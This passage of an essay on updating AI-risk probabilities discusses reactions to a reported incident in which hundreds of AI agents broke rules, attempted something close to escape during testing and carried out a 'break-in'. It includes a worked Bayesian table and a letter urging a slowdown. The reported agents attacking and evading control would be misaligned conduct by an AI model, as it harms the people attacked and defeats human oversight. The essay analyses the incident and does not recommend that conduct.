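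People revised their estimates in different directions. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who works for an AI safety organization and had previously put the risk at 5–15%, largely by feel. The essay gives no new figure, but it describes a serious loss of control as the default outcome unless society responds strongly. It also calls such a response "probably more likely than not", which suggests an estimate below 50%.

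Some of this change is justified. The writer had scoffed at the idea that an AI would try to escape during a laboratory test, and then hundreds of agents did something close to that. Anyone that confident should revise their view on that question a lot. But going from 10% to 40% on catastrophe would require the incident to be six times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. That is hard to defend, because rule-breaking agents could easily appear in a future where people learn to control them. The writer also says the incident's "vividness" removed an emotional barrier. Vividness isn't evidence, but it may have improved the estimate if the earlier one was low because the arguments had seemed convincing but not quite real. In that case, the writer should have made most of the correction before July.

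Scott Alexander makes a similar complaint about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who said the break-in was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander replies that anyone who had read the literature on AI risk should have expected something like this. By the coherence test described earlier, a person who did expect it should barely change their estimate. The feeling alone is not a reason to raise an estimate, though Altman may have learned something from details such as how many agents took part.

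Alexander also criticizes what he takes to be the view of the economist Tyler Cowen, that the incident was reassuring because it did little damage. He compares this to a patient diagnosed with early cancer who decides it can't be serious because the first symptom is a mild cough. The comparison is slightly unfair, since doctors know from many patients how cancer develops, but nobody has seen how attacks by AI agents develop. A mild first incident is a little more likely if such incidents usually stay mild. The invented numbers below illustrate why that isn't enough to make the news good overall for somebody who had doubted that agents would attack anyone.

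| Hypothesis | Before | Likelihood of a mild first attack | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents will not attack anyone on their own | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| They will, and the damage will stay mild | 25% | 1 | 56% |
| They will, and the damage will become severe | 25% | 0.8 | 44% |

The probability of severe damage rises from 25% to 44%. It would have risen to 50% if the mildness of the attack had carried no information, so Cowen's argument, as Alexander reports it, lowers the estimate by about six percentage points here. For someone who was already certain that agents would attack, the same mild incident would lower the probability of severe damage from 50% to 44%. Two people can therefore reasonably revise their estimates in opposite directions after the same news.

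In response to the break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to find ways to deliberately slow AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten, the letter raised the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by less than ten percentage points, because it made an international agreement more likely. An increase of that size seems reasonable for evidence about what powerful people are willing to support. But the letter doesn't commit anyone to slowing down. If a forecaster added five points because an agreement looked more likely, they should remove some of those points for each year that passes without one.
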